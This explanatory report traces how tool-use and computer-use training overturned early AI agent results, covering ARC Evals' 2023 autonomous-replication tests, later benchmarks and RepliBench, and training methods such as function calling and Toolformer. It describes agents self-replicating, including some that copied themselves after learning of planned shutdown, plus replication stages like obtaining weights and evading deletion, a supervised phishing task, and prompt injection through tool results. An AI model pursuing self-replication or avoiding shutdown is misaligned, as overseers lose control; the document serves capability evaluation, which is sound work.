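# Tool-use and computer-use training and the overturning of early AI agent results

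## What did the agent tests of 2023 measure, and with what interface?

A language model only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes, fetches the web pages it requests, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. Tool-use training teaches a model to do things like call functions, run code and browse the web. Computer-use training adds ordinary graphical programs, which the model operates from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

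In 2023, evaluators tested how dangerous the leading models might be as agents. They took models that read and wrote text and explained the tools in a prompt. The resulting agents failed at most of what they tried. Later models, which developers train directly on tool use, succeed at many similar tasks. The central case from 2023 is a set of tests by ARC Evals, a small team that Elizabeth Barnes ran at the Alignment Research Center and that is now called METR. The team announced its results on 1 August 2023 in the report *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*.

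### From a model to an agent

Developers build a model such as GPT-4 in two stages, which OpenAI described in the safety documentation attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word across a large body of internet text and produces the base model. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-4, meaning it trained the model further on additional data, with a method that pushes it toward outputs human raters prefer. Post-training, the general name for all training after the first stage, matters to anyone testing a model. OpenAI left the base version of GPT-4 out of its risk analysis because the outside experts it had recruited to probe the model found that version hard to use effectively. It described the post-training of the two versions it did analyse in terms of following instructions, helpfulness and harmlessness, not operating tools.

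Besides the model, an agent needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the program around the model that shows it the task, carries out its actions and returns the results. The scaffold determines the interface, which is what the agent sees and which actions it can take. The interface might be a command line, a fixed list of functions, a text version of the web, or a full screen with a mouse pointer. Two programmers can therefore build quite different agents from the same model.

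*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had already set out the basic pattern, in which a prompt with a few worked examples gets a model to alternate written reasoning with actions, without further training. In the paper's notation, the agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains everything it has observed ($o$) and done ($a$) so far, and it chooses its next action according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Written reasoning also counts as an action, but it only adds text to the context for later steps to use; it affects nothing outside the model and returns no observation. Auto-GPT, an open-source program of 2023, ran a similar loop around a commercial model with access to code, files and the web, and ARC Evals described its own scaffolds as similar to Auto-GPT.

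An agent's performance also depends on how much effort its builders put into elicitation, which means using prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning to get a model to show what it can do. After an evaluation ends, a developer may keep improving its model before the next round of tests, and outsiders who steal the model's weights (the numbers set by training) may do the same with worse intentions. METR (2024) later proposed a safety margin for this reason.

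### What ARC Evals was looking for

ARC Evals defined autonomous replication on its website in 2023 as the ability of an AI system to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The report used a broader term, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which adds the ability to cope with new obstacles. The team worried that if a system with harmful goals could do this and also resist being shut down, nobody could easily put an upper limit on the damage. Evidence that a model could not do it would give a developer a simple, empirically testable argument that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

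Releasing a model to see whether it spreads would be an unwise way to test for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), so the team wrote 12 smaller tasks of the kind a self-replicating system would need to manage, from searching files for a password to fine-tuning an open-source language model. It judged that an agent that failed almost all of them was unlikely to be capable of ARA. An agent that passed them all might still be incapable of ARA, because it could lack another skill that replication requires, such as a dependable way of earning money.

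### One step of the loop

ARC Evals built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Each ran in a loop. In one task, the agent had to telephone a given number and speak a given phrase, using an account with Twilio, a company that lets programs place calls. The prompt began by explaining the available tools and stating the task. The model might then write a few lines of reasoning, followed by a command to install Twilio's software library, with the command enclosed between fixed text markers. The scaffold extracted the command between the markers and ran it on a remote server. It then added the server's response, perhaps an error message, to the end of the prompt and sent the whole prompt back to the model with a request for the next action.

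The model processed all of this as one long document. A command differed from other text only in being enclosed in specific markers, and the model's only information about those markers came from the prompt. The Claude agent used XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets, and the GPT-4 agents used a different set of markers.

In the three GPT-4 prompts in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the evaluators also told the model, falsely, that it had been fine-tuned for this scaffold. Claude had not been fine-tuned for it either, but its prompt did not include the claim. Presumably the aim was to get a model that continues text plausibly to respond as a trained agent would, without the training. At least during the tests before GPT-4's release, OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of the model but no ability to fine-tune them.

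For web browsing, ARC Evals adapted natbot, an existing program that lets a language model control a browser. The tool converted each page into text, and the agent clicked a link or filled in a field by giving that element's identifier. The text left out images and visual layout. One of the 12 tasks was to count the dogs in a picture, and the evaluators expected the agent to find image-recognition software or hand the job to a person rather than look at the picture itself.

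The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was another limit. In an agent loop the prompt grows at every step, and one long web page or installation log can crowd out the record of what the agent has already tried. OpenAI also reported that outside security specialists found GPT-4 could explain some flaws in source code, but only if the code fit in the context window. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists longer context among the released model's improvements that were relevant to the limits that had held back the earlier versions ARC Evals tested.

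People supervised the agents throughout. According to ARC Evals, an overseer ran an action if it was safe and legal, and made up a realistic result if it was not. When an agent sent an email, the message went to a researcher, who replied as the recipient might have. The team also did some modest elicitation, watching for recurring failures and making simple changes to the prompts to see whether the agent could then get past them.

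### What the agents managed

Four agents and 12 tasks make 48 runs. The agents completed 9, partly completed 3, and failed the remaining 36.

*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how a programmer working alone repeated most of the exercise later in 2023, and it shows where the successes were. This agent also ran on GPT-4 but had a different interface. It used function calling, a trained output format in which the model names a declared function and supplies its arguments as structured data, and controlled a real Chrome browser.

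| Task | Completed by at least one ARC Evals agent | Result in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Find the password for an email address in a file system | Yes | Completed, after rewording |
| List the ten most-read BBC articles of the day | Yes | Completed |
| Find the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election on Wikipedia | Yes | Completed |
| Make a phone call through Twilio | Yes | Completed |
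| Set up a Bitcoin wallet | No | Completed |
| Count the dogs in an image | No | Partly completed |
| Name two recent hires at a company and find their email addresses | No | Not completed |
| Install the open-source model GPT-J on a rented server | No (one agent got partway) | Not completed |
| Write a working language-model agent | No | Not completed |
| Write a script that restarts the agent when its machine restarts | No | Not attempted |
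| Obtain a student's university login by a deceptive email | No | Not attempted |
| Fine-tune the model LLaMA-7B to handle longer texts | No | Not attempted |

Three of the four tasks that ARC Evals' agents completed amount to looking something up. The fourth, the phone call, requires working out how to use an unfamiliar service. The agents completed none of the tasks that involved setting up a server and keeping it running, or working on another AI model.

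The reproduction succeeded at one more task, the wallet, but too many other conditions differed to credit the cleaner interface. The agent ran on the programmer's own laptop and had fewer accounts to work with, and the programmer could approve, reject or edit each shell command before it ran. The reproduction does show that the broad pattern of success on easy tasks and failure on hard ones did not depend on one team's code.

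It also found other kinds of failures. GPT-4 refused to search for a user's password until the programmer rephrased the request as a search for information about an email address, and it objected to collecting new employees' email addresses. Such refusals lower an agent's score but don't measure its skill, and they probably came from the post-training that made GPT-4 safer to release. In the dog-counting task, the agent found a suitable tool, Amazon's image-recognition service, but consistently misread the service's response and reported one dog instead of three.

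ARC Evals described the weaknesses of its own agents in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The agents got stuck in loops, repeating an action that had already failed. They hallucinated results, treating information that no tool had returned as real. They also diagnosed errors badly, so a problem that a programmer would fix in a minute could end a run.

In the phishing task, the agent had to research a volunteer, write a persuasive email and put up a fake login page, all under supervision and with no message leaving the organisation. One GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name and based its email on what it found. Its login page was unconvincing, and it never got the page online because it kept clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting company's site. Researching the wrong person looks like poor judgement by the model. The wrong clicks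 could as easily have been caused by the browser, which reduced the site to text. This run alone isn't enough to tell whether the model or the browser was at fault, although ARC Evals did try to sort its agents' failures by cause.

Agents with other scaffolds also got stuck in loops. A year earlier, Yao and colleagues had noticed that their agents sometimes got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. They examined a sample of failed attempts at a question-answering test by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that included these loops. Their agents had only a simple tool for searching Wikipedia, so a complicated interface is unlikely to be the only cause of loops.

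### What ARC Evals concluded

The team concluded that these agents were far from ARA. It thought it highly unlikely that casual users of these versions of GPT-4 or Claude, who had no access to fine-tuning, could come close to it. But the team did not think the four agents captured the models' full abilities, or that their failures set a firm upper bound on what someone else could build from the same models. It thought better scaffolds and prompts would help, and that fine-tuning might too, even fine-tuning aimed at something else. It supported this last point by comparing two versions of GPT-4.

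It is reasonable to infer that an agent that cannot install GPT-J on a rented server will not copy itself around the internet, and nothing since has undermined that inference. Concluding that GPT-4 itself cannot do this also requires assuming that the evaluators had found something close to the best agent the model could support, which ARC Evals denied at the time. OpenAI made a similar qualification in its summary of the earlier tests, noting that the assessments that found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating and gathering resources were "conducted with no task-specific finetuning". METR has also objected to readings that overstate the work's authority. In *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, it described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to say that it had audited either model.

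The tests measured the combination of a model, its post-training, a text-only interface, and at most a few weeks or months of prompt-writing. Any of these could improve separately, and in the following years they mostly improved together. METR now summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours, roughly 180 times as long, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes the progress up to that year to better logical reasoning, better tool use, and greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks.

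That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish which changes let later agents succeed where those of 2023 had failed, or how much each contributed. A newer model may be larger, reason better and have had extensive practice with tools, and its testers may also have given it a better interface than a plain-text list of page elements.

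## Which of the early results have been overturned?

A later agent overturns an early failure if it succeeds at the same tasks under the same rules. Newer agents score far higher than their predecessors on most of the tests from 2023 and 2024, but few of the comparisons keep both the tasks and the rules the same, because maintainers have repaired or replaced tasks and developers have moved their agents to new interfaces. Some failures have also persisted, and the scores don't show what caused the gains.

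### Then and now

SWE-bench, published in October 2023, contains 2,294 problems that people had reported in open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. In the original set-up, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model read them along with the problem report and wrote its whole fix in one attempt, without running anything. Claude 2, then Anthropic's leading model, solved 1.96% of the problems.

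WebArena (July 2023) tests agents on tasks in private copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. GAIA (November 2023) consists of questions with short factual answers that take some browsing, file-reading or calculation to find. OSWorld (April 2024) has 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a script checks the state of the machine afterward.

The later WebArena score below comes from OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced a model that works from screenshots. The later OSWorld score comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' official results as of 7 August 2026. The last two rows cover skills that a self-replicating system would need. Their sources are OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years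 of tests by the institute, a government body.

| Test | Early score | Interface then | Later score | Interface later | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96%, Claude 2 (October 2023) | Problem report and retrieved files; one written fix | 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on SWE-bench Verified | Command line and file editor | None |
| WebArena | 14.4%, GPT-4 (July 2023) | Text version of each page | 58.1%, Computer-Using Agent (January 2025) | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 78.2% |
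| GAIA | 15%, GPT-4 (November 2023) | Plug-ins that a person chose for each question | 67.4%, OpenAI's deep research (February 2025) | Web browsing and Python | 92% |
| OSWorld | 12.2%, GPT-4 (April 2024) | Text list of the items on screen | 86.0%, Claude Fable 5 (August 2026), on OSWorld-Verified | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 72.4% (original test) |
| OpenAI's replication tasks | 0%, GPT-4o (August 2024) | Tools for working on remote machines | No added risk found, Computer-Using Agent (January 2025) | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | None |
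| 11 tasks from RepliBench | Under 5%, best model of early 2023 | Agent with software tools | Over 60%, two models (summer 2025) | Agent with software tools | None |

Early and later results on WebArena and GAIA can be compared fairly directly. Early agents completed about one task in seven, and later ones completed more than half. Both later scores are below the human scores, but they date from early 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. On WebArena, agents designed only for the web had already reached 57.1% when OpenAI published its result, so the general-purpose screen interface barely raised the record. One weakness of GAIA is that its designers published the answers to part of the test, and an agent with a browser could come across them.

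### Gains on revised tests

The gap between 1.96% and 80.9% on SWE-bench somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the later figure comes from SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of the test. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having professional programmers screen a sample of the problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests, then keeping 500 of them. There is also a risk of contamination, because the problems and their accepted fixes come from public websites, and recent web data used to train a model could include both.

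Even so, contamination is unlikely to account for most of the gain. In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 19% of SWE-bench problems with the best public scaffold, about ten times Claude 2's score. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar rise in its internal evaluations of software tasks. In late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of the tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

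OSWorld also has a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, which its maintainers released in July 2025 after repairing tasks that users had reported as broken or ambiguous. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% on the revised version is therefore not strictly comparable with GPT-4's 12.2% or the human score of 72.4%, which both come from the original.

A rough comparison using one model doesn't suggest that the repairs made the test easier. OpenAI reported 38.1% for its Computer-Using Agent on the original OSWorld. In the official results that Yutori reproduces, the developer version of that model scored 31.3% on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 50 steps and 30.5% with a limit of 100. OpenAI had noted that its score rose with the number of steps allowed, so different limits may explain some of the drop.

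Scores also rose on OSWorld-Verified, where the tasks have the same basis throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% in July 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% about a year later. Both worked only from screenshots, couldn't write code, and had up to 100 steps. Fable 5's result comes from a single run, as do most of the official results, but chance alone couldn't produce a 45-point difference.

The improvement looks larger given the change from text to screenshots. GPT-4's 12.2% in 2024 depended on a text list of buttons, menus and fields, and no model in the original study reached 6% from screenshots alone. By 2026, several models scored higher with screenshots than any had with text in 2024. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 87.6% for the largest version of its screenshot-only agent, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. The official results also include an agent that reached 90.2% by writing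 code as well as clicking.

Agents have overturned the early result on short desktop tasks, though the exact margin is somewhat uncertain. OSWorld tasks typically take a person about two minutes and rarely involve more than one or two programs, so an agent can excel at them and still be unable to finish a morning's office work.

### Finishing a long task

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, is a harder test with longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read a guide, operate an old reimbursement portal, match receipts against email and bank records, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Halfway through, an email may arrive that changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should stop and ask the user,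 played by another language model.

The original OSWorld scored each task as a pass or a fail. XLANG Lab instead divides each new task into checkpoints, 27 on average, and computes two results from them. Suppose $s_i$ is the agent's score on task $i$, from 0 for no checkpoints to 1 for all of them, and $N = 108$ is the number of tasks. The definitions in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a scaffold for long tasks, amount to:

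$$\text{binary} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i = 1], \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[s_i = 1]$ equals 1 if the agent satisfies every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that prepares the expense claim correctly except for one wrong receipt might add 0.95 to the partial sum but 0 to the binary sum.

In XLANG Lab's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned an average of only about 43% of the credit ($(54.8 - 20.6)/(100 - 20.6)$).

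Developers have since reported higher scores, which the leaderboard of Steel.dev, a company that supplies browsers for AI agents, collects.

| System | Binary | Partial | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | Its developers, with screen control only |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Its developer, which also helped create the test |
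| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

Scores in company announcements can be mistaken for the share of tasks a model finishes. OpenAI gives 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, but Steel.dev lists this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the binary score in its chart, which counts only finished tasks. That is the better measure of whether an agent could take over a piece of work, because somebody still has to find and fix the errors in a partly correct result.

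Long tasks remain much harder than short ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed any task of more than 163 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best configuration.

Agents now fail for different reasons than when ARC Evals watched one repeatedly click the wrong element. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes few failures to basic screen control or coding. The agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from or repairing mistakes.

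They also worked outside the graphical interface. Across the models that XLANG Lab analysed, terminal commands made up about a quarter of all actions, nearly as many as mouse clicks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to services. A score on a "computer use" test can therefore reflect a lot of programming, unless the testers rule it out, as *Qwen-CUA* did in its main results.

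The early finding that agents usually fail to complete long computer tasks still stands on the evidence so far, though it may soon be overturned. Even on more lenient terms than the official ones, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%, which leaves most tasks unfinished. That is about twice the best score in the original paper, which appeared in June 2026. OpenAI has since moved on to OSWorld 2.1. NewsBricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing* reports a score of 53.8% for GPT-6.1 Terra on that version but doesn't specify which kind of score it is. Other researchers still find a large gap between agents and people. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a November study of agents on desktops, phones and the web that found significant shortfalls on long tasks.

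### Replication

The 2023 result most directly relevant to safety was that agents were far from autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI found much the same with GPT-4o a year later. One task gave the model access to a cloud account and required it to set up an open-source language model there for other programs to use, similar to ARC Evals' task of installing GPT-J on a rented server. Other tasks covered parts of the job or came with hints.

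GPT-4o failed all 100 trials. It completed individual steps, such as logging in to a remote machine, but often spent a long time correcting its own simple mistakes. The automatic grader wrongly passed a few attempts. In one, the model started a server that accepted requests in the right format but had no language model behind it. OpenAI discovered this only by reading the record.

This failure is somewhat more informative than the one in 2023 because OpenAI owned the model and could train it for a test, which ARC Evals could not do. OpenAI said it had used custom training "where relevant" but did not say whether that included these tasks. METR separately tested GPT-4o on 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. In January 2025, after training its Computer-Using Agent to operate a screen, OpenAI again assessed scenarios that included autonomous replication and found no more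 risk than with GPT-4o.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured a large change since 2023 using RepliBench, its set of 20 evaluations of the skills that self-replication requires. The evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying there. The tasks are simplified and run under controlled conditions, and they include getting past a financial service's identity checks and buying time on a cloud computer. The institute has published a trend for 11 of the 20 evaluations.

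The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60%. The institute began testing only in November 2023, so it presumably ran the older model on these tasks later. If so, this is the closest available match to a same-task comparison for replication, and it overturns the early result for the component skills.

The institute considers it unlikely that a current model could replicate itself in the real world, and success on separate stages doesn't show that it could. Models do best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggle more with copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping their access. A real attempt would also have to complete every stage in sequence without being noticed. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only $0.6^4 \approx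 13\%$ of the time. The real stages are neither equally hard nor independent, so this only illustrates how an agent can have a high average success rate across the stages but a low chance of completing them all.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could already replicate themselves. A system succeeded if it created a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it had access to. The team gave each system ten attempts and no detailed instructions. One model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%.

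Most of the disagreement with the British assessment comes from what each group counts as replication. Pan and colleagues mainly used models whose weights anyone can download, so their agents didn't have to steal any. The agents also didn't have to earn money or rent a computer, because the team gave them an isolated environment on its own server to copy themselves to. To count as a success, a copy didn't have to survive an owner's attempts to find and delete it. In ARC Evals' terms, the experiment demonstrates one necessary component but leaves out most of what would make replication hard to stop.

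The team reasonably replies that it tested the process from start to finish, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind had mostly tested fragments, and that it required the copy to be a complete agent that could in principle copy itself again. It also published its scaffold, and argued that other laboratories' negative results are hard to check because those laboratories released too little detail about their own scaffolds. Even on the narrow definition, small and freely available models did something close to the server task that every ARC Evals agent failed.

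Pan and colleagues also describe agents that copied themselves without being explicitly told to, after learning during an unrelated task that someone intended to shut them down. The UK AI Security Institute, however, says there is not yet evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. Both statements can be true only if behaviour doesn't count as spontaneous when researchers designed the scenario to provoke it. That seems a fair reading, although such scenarios can still reveal what a model would do if the circumstances arose.

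None of these replication results comes from the 12 tasks that ARC Evals wrote, so the comparison with 2023 is indirect. It is strongest for setting up models on servers and weak for tasks such as obtaining a student's login with a deceptive email. Running a current model on the original 12 tasks, once with the 2023 text prompt and once with a modern interface, would give a more direct comparison.

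## How is a model trained to call functions, run code and browse?

ARC Evals explained its tools to GPT-4 and Claude in a prompt. Native tool-use training puts that knowledge into the model's weights, so the model can issue actions and respond to their results without worked examples or a description of the format. Developers first choose a format for the actions, then usually train the model in two stages. The model imitates recorded attempts at tasks, then makes its own attempts, which a program scores.

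### The format of a call

On 13 June 2023, seven weeks before ARC Evals published its report, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had fine-tuned for function calling. A developer describes each available function to the model in JSON Schema, a standard notation for what a piece of structured data must contain. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) uses a weather service as one of its examples. A simplified declaration gives the function's name and the arguments it accepts:

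```json
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "parameters": {"location": "string",
                "unit": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}}
```

If a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model can produce a call instead of an ordinary reply:

```json
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Boston", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

The model does nothing more at this point. OpenAI's *Fine tuning with function-calling* points out that OpenAI's service doesn't run the function either, so the developer's own program has to run it. The program then passes the result back and the model continues, in the loop that Willison (2023) described on the day of the release. The result, perhaps a temperature of 12 degrees, arrives as a separate message marked as a tool's output. The model can then answer the user or make another call.

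Running code and browsing fit the same format as other function calls. A code tool is a function whose main argument is the text of a program, and a browser can be a few functions for searching, opening a link and scrolling.

ARC Evals' scaffold ran much the same loop, but with free-text commands in a format specified only in the prompt. A function call has named fields that a program can check before running anything, and the model has been trained on the format. OpenAI trained its models to detect when a request needs a function and to write JSON that matches the function's declaration. It claimed better reliability but gave no error rates in the announcement.

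Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that formats 98% of its calls correctly has a $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$ chance of making 50 calls without a formatting error. Some errors are harmless if the model detects them and tries again, but the 2023 agents were also bad at this.

Even though this format puts tool results in a separate message, a model may still follow instructions contained in a web page or email that a tool returns. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in the same announcement and advised developers to ask the user before doing anything consequential.

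### Imitating recorded attempts

OpenAI trained a model to browse the web long before it released function calling. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with a short list of typed commands, such as searching, following a numbered link and quoting a passage. Any other output counted as an invalid action. GPT-3 couldn't use the browser without being trained on the command format. The team built a graphical version for people, recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of them using it to answer questions, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to issue the same command as the person at each step.

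A recording of this kind is a trajectory, and it mixes text from two sources. The agent supplies the reasoning, the calls and the final answer, while the environment supplies web pages, file listings and error messages. The model should learn to produce only the agent's part. *NeoHorse-1* (2026), a report on training agents, does this with a mask. If the trajectory is a sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ (the words and word fragments that a model processes), then $m_t$ equals 1 for a token in the model's reasoning, calls or replies and 0 for every other token. The training loss is then, in its basic form,

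$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. Reducing the loss makes the recorded calls more likely. In the weather example, the mask is 1 on the call and 0 on the temperature. The model still reads the temperature when it learns to write the answer that follows.

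*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns that if a model is trained on the environment's tokens as well as its own, it will learn to hallucinate the environment's. For example, it may make up a plausible search result instead of using the real one. ARC Evals' agents had a similar fault without any such training, so failing to mask the environment's tokens isn't the only cause. But that mistake is easy to make on a large scale, because most of the text in agent recordings comes from the environment.

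### Toolformer and its filter

Human demonstrations are expensive to collect. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model generate its own examples instead. They gave GPT-J, an open-source model, a prompt with a few examples, and it inserted possible calls to five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search, at various points in a large collection of web text. The team ran the calls and kept those whose results helped GPT-J predict the words that came next.

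One of the paper's example sentences reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Suppose GPT-J proposes a calculator call, 400 / 1400, just before "29%". Let $L^+$ be its prediction loss on the following words when it has seen both the call and the result, 0.29. Let $L^-$ be the lower of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The team kept the call if

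$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau_f,$$

where $\tau_f$ is a threshold. Comparing against a call without its result excludes cases in which the wording of the call is already enough of a hint. The loss covers only the next five tokens and gives the nearest ones the most weight, so a call survives only if it comes right where its result is useful.

With the threshold at 1.0, the filter left 60,974 examples with a Wikipedia search but only 994 with a calculation. The team fine-tuned GPT-J on the original text with the calls that passed the filter inserted. When the trained model began a call, a program paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. On three sets of incomplete factual statements, the trained model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

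This was still far from an agent. The filter selects calls that help with the next few words, so it misses a search that becomes useful only ten steps later. In testing, the team also limited the model to one call per question to stop it from calling tools endlessly without answering.

### Imitating a stronger model

Two papers from October 2023 trained smaller models on trajectories, or records of whole attempts at a task, produced by GPT-4. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 attempt six kinds of task, including online shopping, database queries and a text-based game of household chores. They kept 1,866 trajectories, nearly all from tasks GPT-4 had completed correctly, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat models on a mixture of these and ordinary conversations. A small model trained on unfiltered trajectories did considerably worse than one trained on the filtered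 set.

The largest model's success rate on the household game rose from 6% to 86%, above GPT-4's 78%. It had trained on that kind of task, so the more important test was six kinds of task it had not trained on. Zeng and colleagues combined the scores on these into an index, scaled so that the models they compared average 1. GPT-3.5 scored 1.49 and GPT-4 scored 2.13. They also trained versions of Llama 2 on only one half of the mixture.

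| Llama 2 model | Before training | Conversations only | Agent trajectories only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

For the two smaller models, nearly all of the improvement on unfamiliar tasks came from the conversations. Training on agent trajectories alone made those models worse. Only the largest model gained much from adding trajectories to the conversations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the conversations, so training on them was also a way of learning from stronger models. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a fully open model for mathematics and web research, also reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone damages a model's ability to interact.

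Zeng and colleagues also compared the errors before and after training. Llama 2 often issued invalid actions or repeated itself, and the trained models made these errors much less often. In one task, the largest Llama 2 model got an error from a function call, refused to correct the call and told the user to implement the function. The trained version supplied a correct call. In the household game, the original model repeated an action that wasn't working, much as ARC Evals' agents had, while the trained version tried something else.

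*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) used a narrower task, answering questions with a Google search tool. The study fine-tuned each model on 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories and compared it with the same model given a few examples in its prompt. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's score from 31.4% to 39.2% and the smallest Llama 2's from 14.8% to 26.2%. GPT-4 scored 42.0% with prompting alone. Fine-tuning also cut GPT-3.5's time per question from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds, because the prompt no longer had to include examples.

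Models needed different amounts of data just to learn the format. GPT-3.5 did well after 100 trajectories. The Llama models couldn't learn the pattern of thoughts and actions from 100 or 200, but 500 were enough.

Imitation also taught some recovery from errors. When Chen and colleagues made the search tool return "None" half of the time, the prompted GPT-3.5's score fell from 31.4% to 20.8%, while the fine-tuned one's fell only from 39.2% to 33.6%. When the tool returned random results instead, the fine-tuned model lost two points. Chen and colleagues suggest this is probably because GPT-4 had run into useless search results in the recordings and worked around them. In another example, a model trained on ordinary trajectories kept making similar searches that failed, while a model whose training data also included pauses for reflection changed its approach.

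But a model can imitate only what the recordings contain, and selecting successful attempts tends to remove the mistakes it could learn to recover from. Nakano and colleagues thought demonstrations alone were unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. *COMPUTERRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of desktop agents, makes the same point about imitating a stronger model, and adds that agents trained only by imitation usually generalise poorly and recover from few errors.

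### Reinforcement learning on whole attempts

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever it did in the better ones. Nakano and colleagues had already tried this in 2021. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. The browsing model then practised writing answers that the reward model rated highly. The gain was modest, with people preferring its answers to those of the imitation-only model 58% of the time. The best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning. The imitation-only model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the team chose the one that the reward model rated highest. People preferred these answers to the imitation-only model's usual ones 68% of the time.

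Recent training recipes often score tool tasks with a program, called a checker, instead of a model of human preferences. The checker in *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agent made the right changes to a database or a set of files, and whether the tools returned the right information. The agent doesn't have to follow the reference solution's steps, so the checker can give credit for an approach its designers never considered.

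In an attempt, the model's output alternates with the tools' results. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, an attempt ends when the model replies without calling a tool, when it reaches its limit on calls or text, or when the software fails.

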